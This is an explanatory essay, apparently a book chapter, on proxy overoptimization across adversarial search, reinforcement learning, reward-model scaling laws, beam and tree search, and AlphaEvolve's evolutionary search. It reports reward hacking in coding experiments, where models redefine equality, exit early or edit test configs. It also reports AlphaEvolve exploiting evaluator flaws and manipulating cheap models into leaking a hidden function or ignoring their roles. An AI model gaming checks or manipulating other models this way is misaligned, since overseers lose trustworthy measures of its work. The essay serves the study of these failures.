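Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues (2023), in *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*, measured how performance changes with distance from the training data. They took models trained on versions of a small protein, GB1, with one or two mutations, and searched for versions with 5 to 50 mutations that the models predicted would bind strongly to an antibody. They then tested thousands of these in yeast. Their search used random changes, but the question of how far U can be trusted is the same for gradient ascent.

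Success was high at 5 and 10 mutations and fell sharply beyond that. With the two simplest kinds of model, nearly all the designs at 5 and 10 mutations bound better than the natural protein. Some of the more complex models produced designs with 50 mutations that apparently still folded but no longer bound the antibody. For those designs, U still reflected one part of V, a stable shape, but not binding, which was the part that mattered for the task.

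Choosing a model by its accuracy on held-out data would have led the researchers to the wrong one. The more complex models predicted the effects of four mutations well, but tended to do worse than the simple ones when used to design proteins with 5, 10 or 20. Good average accuracy near the training data doesn't show that a model will correctly rank the candidates a search selects farther away.

Disagreement between models was a more useful warning. Fahlberg and colleagues trained 100 copies of one network from different random starting points. The copies' predictions were close to one another within two mutations of the natural protein and diverged steadily beyond that, and some were implausibly extreme. They then defined a cautious U as the fifth percentile of the 100 predictions, so a design scored well only if nearly all the predictions for it were high. This version produced the most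 distant working design, which had 20 mutations and bound much more weakly than the natural protein.

### Keeping the search near the data

Conservative objective models, introduced by Brandon Trabucco and colleagues in 2021, adjust U before the search begins. During training, a few steps of gradient ascent find designs where U may be too high, and training then lowers U on those designs. *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (2025) argues that a few gradient steps may not reveal all the regions where U is unreliable. The digit classifier's 15 rounds of retraining raise the same concern, because correcting U on the failures from one search left others for the next search to find.

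A simpler option is to restrict the search to inputs near the training data. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) measures a wing's distance from the 20 most similar wings in the training data and rejects any design beyond a fixed threshold. This directly controls distance from the proxy's training data, whereas a KL penalty controls distance from the base distribution. The method needs a sensible measure of similarity, which is easier to find for wing shapes than for text.

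A third approach restores the term for how likely an input is. Kim and colleagues write the target as p(x) × p(y | x), where p(x) comes from a generative model of realistic designs and p(y | x) is the predicted chance that design x has the desired property y. Nguyen and colleagues had suggested in 2014 that a model of p(x) could be used to identify fooling images, but the generative models of the time couldn't handle large photographs.

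For the linear score from earlier, suppose the coordinates of ordinary inputs are independent and standard normal, and the search maximizes λU plus the log-density of the input. Moving a coordinate by ε adds λε to this objective through U and subtracts ε²/2 through the log-density, so the best ε is λ for every coordinate. At λ = 0.01, the search stops after raising U by 4.4 standard deviations, however many steps it takes. Without the log-density term, it would keep raising U forever.

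*Proteína-Complexa*, described in *Scaling Atomistic Protein Binder Design with Generative Pretraining and Test-Time Compute* (2026), applies this idea to proteins. It trains a generative model on natural and predicted structures, then searches that model's outputs for designs with high predictor scores. With the same amount of computing, it produced more successful binders than earlier hallucination methods. Success was again judged by computer predictions, so the comparison shows that a generative model makes the search for high U more efficient, but not how much it improves V.

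All these methods give up possible gains for reliability. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) points out that the best designs may lie where the data are sparse, so a search that stays close to the data could miss them. Developers who can test new designs can instead build some of the uncertain ones, measure V, and retrain U on the results before searching further.

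## Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs

Gradient ascent on an input follows the slope of U. On-policy reinforcement learning also follows a gradient, but it needs only the scores U gives to answers the model has written, so U can be something without a slope, such as a set of unit tests.

### Reweighting sampled answers

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) write the quantity that training maximizes as the average of A × log π(y) over answers y from the current model. π(y) is the model's probability of writing y, and A, the advantage, is the answer's score relative to other answers to the same prompt. Training takes the gradient of log π(y) and treats A as a fixed number.

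*Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in eight passes a test, its advantage is about 2.6 and the others get about −0.4. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, even if a tiny change to one answer would have made it pass.

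Updates affect even answers the model hasn't written, because all answers depend on the same parameters. Making one polite answer more likely will probably make other polite answers more likely. But this spillover depends on which answers the model treats as similar, and U doesn't directly determine that.

### Sampling, then amplification

The model must therefore first produce a rare behavior by chance, and then repeated updates must make it common. Suppose a behavior scores well on U and has a probability of one in a million. On average, the model writes a million answers before the behavior first appears. After that, doubling its odds 20 times raises its probability to 51 percent.

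| Starting probability | Average draws before it first appears | Doublings to reach about 50% | KL from the base model at 50% (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 2.8 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 20 | 6.2 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 30 | 9.7 |

Making the behavior a thousand times rarer makes the first stage take a thousand times as long but adds only about ten doublings to the second. The strange text from the previous section, which gradient-guided search found, had a probability of about one in 10⁵⁸². Amplifying it would take only about 1,900 doublings, but no training run would ever sample it.

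The first stage also takes most of the time. Suppose each appearance of the behavior doubles its odds. The first appearance takes a million draws on average, the second 500,000, the third 250,000, and so on, for a total of about 2 million. The last ten doublings, from one in a thousand to about half of all answers, take only about 2,000 of those draws. Someone who reads a few hundred answers at regular intervals would probably not see the behavior until near the end.

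Best-of-n would need about 700,000 draws per answer to return this behavior half the time. Reinforcement learning does the search once, during training, and stores the result in the model's parameters.

Reinforcement learning can also find an exploit in steps. Suppose an exploit has two parts, each with a probability of one in a thousand, and the first part alone raises U a little. Training can find the first part after about a thousand draws, make it common, and then find the second after about a thousand more. Without a reward for the first part, the model has to produce both at once, which takes about a million draws.

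The experiments in *Countdown-Code* (2026) fit this two-stage account. Most of the models tested did not exploit a flawed U during reinforcement learning and improved at the real task instead. Several began exploiting it when the researchers first fine-tuned them on data that included examples of the exploit, presumably because the fine-tuning made the exploit common enough to sample. Llama 3.1 8B almost never used it even then, so raising the starting probability wasn't always enough.

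### Gold and proxy reward models

The best-known measurements of overoptimization come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as V. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers from the policy, marking the higher-scoring answer in each. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing.

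They then optimized a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. V was measured in standard deviations of the gold score, with the starting policy at zero. Under both methods, V rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves:

best-of-n: V = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: V = d × (α − β × ln d)

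The values of α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different forms rather than by deriving them. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it probably fails for very small changes.

In these formulas, the peak is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

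| Method | α | β | KL at the peak | V at the peak | KL when V is back to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1.0 | 0.2 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.6 | 0.2 | 55 | 1.48 | 403 |

The real results had the same pattern. Reinforcement learning took much more KL than best-of-n to improve V, and also to damage it, but V reached a higher peak. KL grows roughly with the logarithm of n in best-of-n, whereas in reinforcement learning it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, because each update started from the previous one. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal U instead of equal KL, they looked much more alike.

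Larger proxies were more robust. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the proxy's size, so the improvement came from a lower β. Because β is in the exponent, a small reduction can have a large effect. In the invented example, reducing β from 0.2 to 0.15 would double the height of the peak and move it from 55 nats to 403.

Making the policy larger had less effect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher V and gained less from optimization, but its V peaked at almost the same KL. The gap between U and V was also nearly the same, so the larger policy was no better at exploiting the proxy. The comparison covered only two policy sizes.

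Gao and colleagues also tried adding a KL penalty. It made V level off earlier, but V at any given KL was about the same as without the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. It also raised U at a given KL, which widened the gap between U and V. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

### Was the decline extremal Goodhart?

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, partly by elimination. If U were V plus independent noise, and both V and the noise were normally distributed, V would keep rising with U. It didn't, so either the noise was of another kind or something besides regressional Goodhart contributed. They expected that optimization had moved the answers outside the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy might learn to reward length and keep rewarding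 it past the point where it helps.

The setup makes this plausible because the proxies learned from pairs of the policy's own answers, so a policy that moved away from the base distribution also moved away from the proxies' training data. But Gao and colleagues didn't measure how far the later answers were from that data, or test which features the proxies scored wrongly. Heavy-tailed independent error could also make V rise and then fall back toward its starting level. Such error can't explain why the fitted curves eventually go below that level, but the curves may not be reliable at high KL.

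*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric explanation that doesn't depend on the model producing unfamiliar answers. It describes each policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible occupancy measures form a many-dimensional shape with flat faces. Average U and average V are both linear over this shape, so each has a fixed direction in which it rises fastest.

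If the angle between the directions of U and V is less than 90 degrees, a policy that starts inside the shape and moves in U's direction also improves V. Eventually it reaches a face of the shape and has to move along it, which still raises U but may lower V.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose U rises fastest to the right and V rises fastest 60 degrees above that. Each unit of movement to the right raises V by 0.5. If the policy then meets a wall that forces it to move down 0.8 for every 0.6 it moves right, each unit along the wall raises U by 0.6 and lowers V by about 0.39. If the angle between the two directions were only 20 degrees, the same movement would raise V by 0.29. At this wall, V starts to fall only if the angle is greater than about 37 degrees.

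In this account, the relation between the two rewards never changes. V starts to fall because the policy has run out of changes that improve both, much as in the earlier examples with scarce resources. Later faces bring further risks because U's direction is closer to perpendicular to each successive face.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They used an exact planning method, so the agents didn't have to learn by sampling. V rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases. That figure depends on how they generated the pairs of rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real training. They also derived a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the fall.

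### More preference data and fresh reward models

Developers can respond to a failing proxy by training a new one on the policy's latest answers. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if developers split a run into k equal parts and train a fresh reward model for each. Each part covers a distance of d/k and adds (d/k) × (α − β × ln(d/k)) to V. Adding the parts gives the original result plus

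β × d × ln k.

In the invented example, a run that ends at the peak reaches 1.48 with one reward model and about 2.5 with two. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same for each new proxy and that the distances add. Gao and colleagues didn't test it, and they expected it to fail if the parts became too short.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tests repeated retraining, again with a gold reward model as V. Overoptimization decreased with each round, but the improvements began to level off after three. The formula also predicts smaller gains from each additional round, since ln k grows slowly.

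Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they couldn't find a clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the proxy learns from M comparisons. If every answer is relevant to the prompt, the gain in V can't exceed

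σ × √(2 × the smaller of KL and ln(1 + 2M)).

M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and in this model they carry no information about any others. A search can't do better than choosing the best of those 2M, however far it moves. More KL than that choice requires brings no benefit and may do harm. Ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats of KL.

To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as V and trained much smaller proxies on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. The peak in V grew roughly in proportion to √(ln M), which rises by only about 40 percent over that range. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth is slow.

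Aouad and colleagues, however, used best-of-n and a reweighting of 8,192 answers from the base model instead of training any policies. The reweighting approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but it can't move more than 9 nats from an even mix of the answers, while trained policies can go much further.

A 2024 study by Rafael Rafailov and colleagues, cited by Aouad and colleagues, found that V also rises and then falls in methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *RePO* (2025) reports that the reinforcement learning curve of Gao and colleagues also fits a newer method of this kind, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of V.

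### Does training stay close to the base model?

Reinforcement learning moves a model's outputs further from where they started than best-of-n does, but it seems to move them less than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy answers from another source. Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, science questions, tool use and a robot task. Their reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had a smaller KL divergence from the original model and had lost less of their earlier ability.

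They attribute this to the model learning from its own answers. They compared four training methods on the science questions. The two that used the model's own answers kept it closer to the base model than the two that used outside answers, whether or not the method also penalized wrong answers. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of their tests, so the penalty wasn't the main reason reinforcement learning preserved old abilities.

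Shenfeld and colleagues also proved that when rewards are only 0 or 1, training converges, under certain conditions, to the policy closest in KL to the starting model among those that always get a reward of 1. This policy drops the failing answers and keeps the passing ones in their original proportions. If the starting model passes once in a million attempts, even this closest policy is 13.8 nats away.

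A preference for policies close to the base model favors an exploit when the exploit is the closest solution. Suppose a base model solves a programming problem honestly once in 10,000 attempts and fools the tests once in 100. The closest policy that always passes the tests fools them 99 percent of the time, and its KL divergence from the base model is 4.6 nats. A policy that always solved the problem honestly would be at least 9.2 nats away.

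### Questions gained and lost

Another way to measure reach is to test whether training lets a model solve problems that the base model couldn't. In *The Invisible Leash?* (2025, revised October 2026), Wu, Xuan and colleagues gave models up to thousands of attempts at each question, both before and after training. They counted a question as solved if at least one attempt passed the check.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
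|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Training made every model more accurate on a single attempt, but the questions each model could no longer solve outnumbered the ones it newly solved. On a counting task, for example, ProRL-1.5B-v1 answered 28 percent of questions correctly on its first attempt, compared with 4 percent for its base model. With 1,024 attempts per question, it solved 30 percent of the questions, while the base model solved 40 percent.

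The losses are a little surprising, because Wu and colleagues prove that no question would become harder to solve if training only reweighted the answers to each question by a reward of 0 or 1. Every right answer would become at least as likely as before. Real training must therefore do something else as well. One likely cause of the losses is that updates for one question change the answers to others. Another is that each update reinforces only the right answers that happened to be sampled, which can make the others less likely.

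Mingjie Liu and colleagues had been more optimistic when they introduced ProRL in 2025, describing it as a form of prolonged training that expands what a model can solve. ProRL periodically resets the reference model for the KL penalty, so the policy can keep moving without the penalty growing ever larger. Several of its developers also co-wrote *The Invisible Leash?*. *The Invisible Leash?* reports lasting gains on a few tasks. On one called boxnet, the model trained with ProRL solved 49 percent of the questions within 16,384 attempts, compared with 35 percent for the base model.

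Some of the disagreement is about whether a model counts as able to solve a problem if it needs thousands of attempts. On a hard graph-coloring task, the base model solved none of the questions on its first attempt but 90 percent within 4,096 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved 88 percent on its first attempt. Someone asking whether training created a new ability might call this a small expansion, but for extremal Goodhart it is a large move from the base model's usual outputs, because training made very rare answers common.

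Failing to find an answer also doesn't prove that the model can't produce it. After 8,192 failed attempts, the success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,700 at 95 percent confidence. The base model also often gave answers in a form that the checker rejected, so Wu and colleagues had to clarify the instructions and accept more formats to compare the models fairly.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the view that short training mostly brings out existing abilities. On 29 grade-school math problems, a model's most likely answer was wrong before training and right afterward. The untrained model still solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Longer training modestly improved reasoning, but it improved formatting much more.

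Developers can also change what a model samples so that it finds useful answers it would otherwise rarely produce. Lee and colleagues added a short hint, such as the name of a theorem, to many of the training prompts without giving the solution. If a hint raises the probability of a useful answer from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the average number of draws needed to find one falls from 10,000 to 100. Part of the training then teaches the model to give such answers without the hint.

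With eight answers per prompt, this method raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 48.9 percent. Ordinary GRPO needed 32 answers per prompt to reach 48.7 percent, and with 64 its accuracy was only 45.1 percent. Lee and colleagues used hints to find correct solutions, but wider exploration would also find more of a proxy's errors if U rewarded them.

### Why finding solutions differs from finding proxy errors

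Reinforcement learning may still reach a proxy's errors even when the model solves few new questions, because an exploit may need only one step while a correct solution to a hard problem may need dozens. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes coding experiments with three loopholes in the tests. A program could redefine equality so that comparisons succeed, exit before a test fails, or change the file that configures the tests. A model may know how to do any of these even if it can't solve the problem.

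An exploit can also work on many questions. If a training run covers 10,000 prompts with 100 answers each, an exploit that appears once in a million answers should appear about once, and the model may then use it on other prompts. An equally rare correct answer to one specific question would probably never appear in the 100 attempts at that question.

Training that leaves a model unable to solve some questions its base model could solve isn't necessarily safe either. A model that gives the same bad answer every time has less variety than its base model and no new abilities, but it has fully exploited the proxy. In the earlier example with three answers, training that turned the 2 percent answer into the only answer would have this effect.

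Some proxy errors can appear without any training on the task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted a set of small grid worlds, originally designed to test the safety of reinforcement learning agents, for language models. Without this training, leading models often scored well on the visible reward and poorly on a hidden safety measure, and reinforcement learning didn't correct the problem.

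### Exploits that appear late

If an exploit starts out rare, a training run can look healthy for a long time before U and V diverge. Even then, the divergence can't be detected from U alone. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter search agent whose reward combined several measures. The reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The fix was to make the rest of the reward depend on a correct answer.

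Reward can rise while accuracy falls for at least two reasons. The agent may have sampled a rare exploit and then amplified it, or it may have used up the changes that improved both U and V, as in Karwowski and colleagues' geometric explanation. Logs of how often the exploit appeared early in training could help distinguish the two.

In the coding experiments with three loopholes, the models improved in three ways before they began exploiting the flawed tests regularly. They first became better at judging whether their code was correct, then at predicting whether it would pass the tests, and then at reasoning about exploits. Tracking these abilities might therefore give developers an earlier warning than waiting for V to fall.

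*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes limiting the direction of training instead. It argues that useful changes to the parameters mostly follow one steady direction, and that exploitation begins when updates drift away from it. Its method removes the parts of each update that point elsewhere. This controls how the parameters move, which may be a poor predictor of how far the outputs move. In a small image-recognition experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of parameter changes was a much worse predictor of forgetting than KL.

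Fixing the proxy late in training may not undo what the model has learned. In the coding experiments, when the researchers closed some loopholes, models moved to the remaining ones. Rewarding V directly suppressed the visible exploits, but the underlying abilities stayed high. When the flawed tests came back, exploitation returned quickly, and the models didn't have to rediscover the exploits.

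## Tree search, evolutionary search and planning

A search can produce worse results simply because it is better at maximizing its objective. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, applied three searches to the same translation model and the same 2,169 English sentences, so any difference between the German translations came from the search. U was the probability the model gave to a translation. V was the translation's quality, which they measured with BLEU, a 0 to 100 score for overlap with a human translation.

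Greedy search takes the most probable next token at every step. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial translations, extends each of them, and keeps the best of the results. Exact search finds the translation with the highest U of all. There are more 20-word translations than atoms in the observable universe, but exact search doesn't have to score them all. Adding a token always lowers a translation's probability, so the search can drop any partial translation that is already less probable than a complete one it has found.

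| Search | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the highest-U translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The translation with the highest U was empty for just over half the sentences, and for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. The two weaker searches did well because they usually failed to find the maximum. Increasing the beam width from 10 to 100 took ten times as long and found the maximum only slightly more often, but BLEU still fell because the translations became too short. With a larger and more carefully tuned model, the empty translation still had the highest U for 25.8 percent of sentences.

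### Why the highest-scoring output can be a rare one

In this case U is the base model's own probability, yet the output that maximizes it is one the model hardly ever produces. The same thing happens with a loaded coin. If the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but that sequence turns up only about once in 10²² attempts. Each sequence with about 60 heads is less probable, but there are so many of them that nearly every attempt produces one.

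*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) shows that even a model that has learned its data perfectly can give its highest probability to a bad output. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts for a scientific paper, and one training example in a trillion is instead one of ten equally common bad outputs, such as a blank. Each bad output then has a probability of 10⁻¹³, while each good abstract has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Exact search for the most probable output therefore returns a bad one every time, although sampling returns one only once in a trillion attempts. For a short sentence with only 20 good translations, the ten bad outputs would have to make up more than a third of the data before exact search returned one.

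Measuring KL divergence doesn't reveal the bad output either. A policy that always gives one of the bad outputs is 30 nats from the base model, while a policy that always gives one specific good abstract is 69 nats away. A policy doesn't necessarily have to move far to produce an output with a high U, at least when U is the model's own probability.

Other kinds of error have the opposite effect. Suppose the data consist of 100-word stories in which each word has a 10 percent chance of a spelling error. Samples contain ten errors on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none. (Yoshida and colleagues give the chance of an error-free story as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but that is the chance that every word has an error.) Each word is still more likely to be right than wrong, so the most probable story has no errors. Searching for high probability therefore removes common errors that take many forms, but it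 finds rare errors that are always the same.

Developers need some protection against implausible tokens. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model with a 3 percent chance of producing one at each step, which is almost certain to produce at least one over 500 tokens. Developers usually make improbable tokens rarer at each step and then sample, rather than use beam search, which works poorly for open-ended text.

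### Larger and newer language models

Yoshida and colleagues ran exact search on 1,000 prompts with three versions of LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter language model from 2023. The highest-scoring answer was empty for 70.7 percent of prompts with the base model, 16 percent with Alpaca and 7.7 percent with Guanaco. Alpaca and Guanaco are versions that other developers had trained to follow instructions. Many of the non-empty answers were good, but some copied the prompt, and for 46 prompts Alpaca's top answer was a placeholder for no output.

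Empty answers were more common for open-ended prompts, as expected from the argument about 2¹⁰⁰ abstracts. When LLaMA's top answer was not empty, the prompt usually asked for a fact with a single answer. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) also concludes that the problem persisted as models grew.

The evidence on more recent models is less direct. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested Qwen and Olmo models on six benchmarks with eight ways of choosing an answer. Within a benchmark, answers that a model gave higher probability were usually more likely to be correct, and this relation was very strong on mathematics problems. But changing a method's settings to produce more probable answers was about as likely to lower accuracy as to raise it. Among repeated answers to the same question, probability was a poor guide to which were correct.

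One possible explanation for these results is that easy questions get answers that are both probable and correct. U then correlates with V across questions, but a search chooses between answers to one question, where the correlation is weak. A developer who checked U on a whole benchmark would therefore overestimate how much it could help a search. The tests don't show whether these models also assign the highest U to degenerate answers, because the searches were weak, using at most three beams or the best of 32 samples.

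Changing U can make exact search much safer. Stahlberg and Byrne tested this on the roughly half of the sentences where they could run the comparison. Exact search scored 27.2 BLEU with plain probability and 36.4 with log-probability divided by translation length. Ordinary beam search with width 10 still did slightly better, at 37.0.

When Yoshida and colleagues required each translation to be at least a quarter as long as the original sentence, the search often returned translations only a little longer than the minimum. When they instead fixed the exact length, the highest-scoring translations were nearly always fluent and relevant, as long as the length allowed a complete sentence. They could do this only for lengths up to 12 tokens.

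### Tree search with a learned scorer

Beam search can also work on whole steps of reasoning, with a separate scorer to rank them. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (U. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) used a version that generates k possible next steps for each of k partial solutions, then keeps the best k of the resulting k². With k = 4, it scores 16 candidates per step, or 384 over the maximum of 24 steps.

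Best-of-384 can make an answer at most 384 times as likely as it was under the base model. The tree search has a much weaker limit because it selects again at every step. Keeping 4 of 16 candidates can make a given next step up to 4 times as common among those kept, and over 24 steps these factors can multiply to more than 10¹⁴.

Dalal and colleagues tried two scorers on 5,975 questions in ten subjects: the model's own confidence in the text so far, and a network trained to judge whether the latest step was correct. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the width rose from 1 to 4.

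| Model | Own confidence as U | Trained scorer as U |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 0 | +3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.4 | +6.2 |
| Mistral-7B | −3.9 | +8.9 |

They explain the difference with a formula for the largest useful number of candidates:

n = 1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²)),

where Δ is the difference in quality between right and wrong steps and σ is the standard deviation of the scorer's error. If the two are equal, n is 2.6, which is too few even for a width of 2. If Δ is 2.33 times σ, n is 16, which allows a width of 4. If it is 3 times σ, n is 91, which allows a width of 9. Improving the scorer a little can therefore be worth more than a great deal of extra search.

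The experiment is only a loose test of this formula. The trained scorer was still helping at the greatest width tested, so no turning point appeared. The formula also assumes that errors are independent and equally large for right and wrong steps. As explained earlier, such errors can't push average V below its starting point, so if accuracy really fell below that of a single sample, the scorer must have systematically favored wrong steps. The fall is also uncertain, since Llama's 5.4-point drop is only about one and a half times the standard error of the difference.

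### How evolutionary search accumulates changes

Evolutionary search scores a population of candidates, makes altered copies of the best ones, scores those, and repeats. The limit on best-of-n doesn't apply, because after the first generation the candidates no longer come from the base distribution.

As with the two-part exploit in reinforcement learning, building on earlier versions helps when each step raises U. If a program needs ten such changes, and each new version has a 1 percent chance of containing the next one, evolution needs about 1,000 versions. The best of 1,000 independent attempts would have at most a 1-in-10¹⁷ chance of containing all ten.

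AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, applies this method to computer programs. A language model rewrites some of the better programs, an evaluator runs and scores the new versions, and the best become the starting point for the next round. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. Usually, each program was itself a search method with a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best mathematical object found so far. It could try millions of candidates in that time. Progress therefore accumulated in both the programs and the objects they produced.

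The language model limits this search by proposing the kind of code that people write. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that this favors simple, structured objects, which are often the best ones in mathematics. But familiar kinds of code can still produce objects that nobody would have thought of.

They also found that the system does best when U is smooth enough to climb. For a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, a score based on the distances between them worked better than a count of how many touched. The same smoothness could lead a search toward a loophole if getting partway there also raises U.

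### Loopholes that AlphaEvolve found

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. The first problem they tried asked for a function that makes a certain ratio of integrals as large as possible, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the numerical method and got an impossibly high score. This is a clear case of extremal Goodhart, because such methods are accurate for ordinary smooth functions but not for ones this irregular. The researchers say they would now allow only step functions with fixed step widths, a restriction that had worked well on similar problems.

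Another task was to find how few triangles a graph can contain at each density of edges. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs, each giving one point on a chart of triangles against edges. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, with a smaller area being better. But a straight line between two possible graphs can pass through combinations of edges and triangles that no graph can have. AlphaEvolve spaced its points so that the lines cut off as much of the true area as possible.

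The researchers noticed the error because mathematicians had already solved this problem, and the score was better than the proven optimum. On an unsolved problem, they could have mistaken the same false score for a discovery. They replaced the straight lines with limits that hold for every graph. For example, adding edges can raise the density of triangles by at most three times the increase in the density of edges. With this evaluator, the search converged to the correct answer.

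Two other experiments let the evolving programs send questions to a cheap language model. In the first, the program had to identify a hidden mathematical function, which the model had access to but was instructed not to reveal. AlphaEvolve found questions that sometimes made the model reveal the function, and the best programs were the ones that did this fastest. The researchers then restricted the replies to yes or no. This stopped the leak, but the model's often wrong answers became the new obstacle.

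The second was a logic puzzle with three guards, played by cheap models, and a top prize of $110. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that guarantees the top prize if the guards follow their rules, but it won only $83 on average because the models misunderstood the complicated questions. The search first tried clearer wording, then messages that manipulated the models into ignoring their roles. The average rose to the full $110, but the final program no longer solved the puzzle as the researchers had written it.

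The researchers anticipated some loopholes. In the problem about touching cylinders, nearly parallel cylinders could have exploited small numerical errors, so the evaluator required every contact to be inside a box with sides of length 100. These individual cases show that a search can find such errors even when its authors include leading mathematicians and the goal is precisely defined, but not how often evolutionary search exploits an evaluator.

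### Exact checkers

If an evaluator never accepts a wrong answer, more search can only help, however far it moves from the base distribution. In the earlier formula for pass/fail tests, accuracy levels off at the share of passing answers that are right, which is 100 percent for such an evaluator.

Exact checking is often slow, so Georgiev and colleagues sometimes compared two evaluators for the same problem. One used ordinary computer arithmetic, which is fast but rounds numbers and so can accept invalid candidates. The other used exact fractions, which are slower but more reliable. A search could explore with the first and confirm its results with the second, but it might then spend much of its time on candidates that the second rejects.

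Some of AlphaEvolve's best results were on problems where checking is easy. One problem is to find the largest number of points that can be placed on a 64 by 64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had reached 110 and guessed that 112 was possible, but had not found an example after months of trying. AlphaEvolve found one in a few days, with advice from the researchers about its likely shape. A computer can check every set of three points, so the check works however unusual the arrangement is.

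Proof checkers such as Lean extend this to statements about infinitely many cases. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. For a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a construction in three dimensions, a second AI system wrote a proof that it works, and a third turned the proof into one that Lean accepted. In four and five dimensions the proofs were too difficult for the third system, so the researchers checked them by hand.

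*EPOCH* (Guo, Mo and colleagues, 2026) combines evolutionary search with more demanding checks. The system proposes each candidate together with a way to refute it. It classes the evidence as supporting, refuting or unresolved, and keeps only candidates with support. It produced two new results that Lean checked. One is an inequality that holds in every dimension, which numerical testing could not have established. The other is a nine-element counterexample to a proposed ordering of certain coefficients, and the researchers extended it to an infinite family.

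EPOCH's results on ordinary benchmarks are less clear-cut. On 12 tasks that reward faster algorithms, it scored 0.65 during the search, compared with 0.53 for the next best system. The researchers then froze the programs from seven tasks and ran them on 32 inputs the search had not used. EPOCH was still ahead on average, but only by 0.04. The two comparisons cover different sets of tasks, so the smaller lead doesn't measure how much of the gain was false. Matrix factorization gives clearer evidence, because EPOCH made one of its largest gains there during the search, but its advantage reversed to −0.27 on the new inputs.

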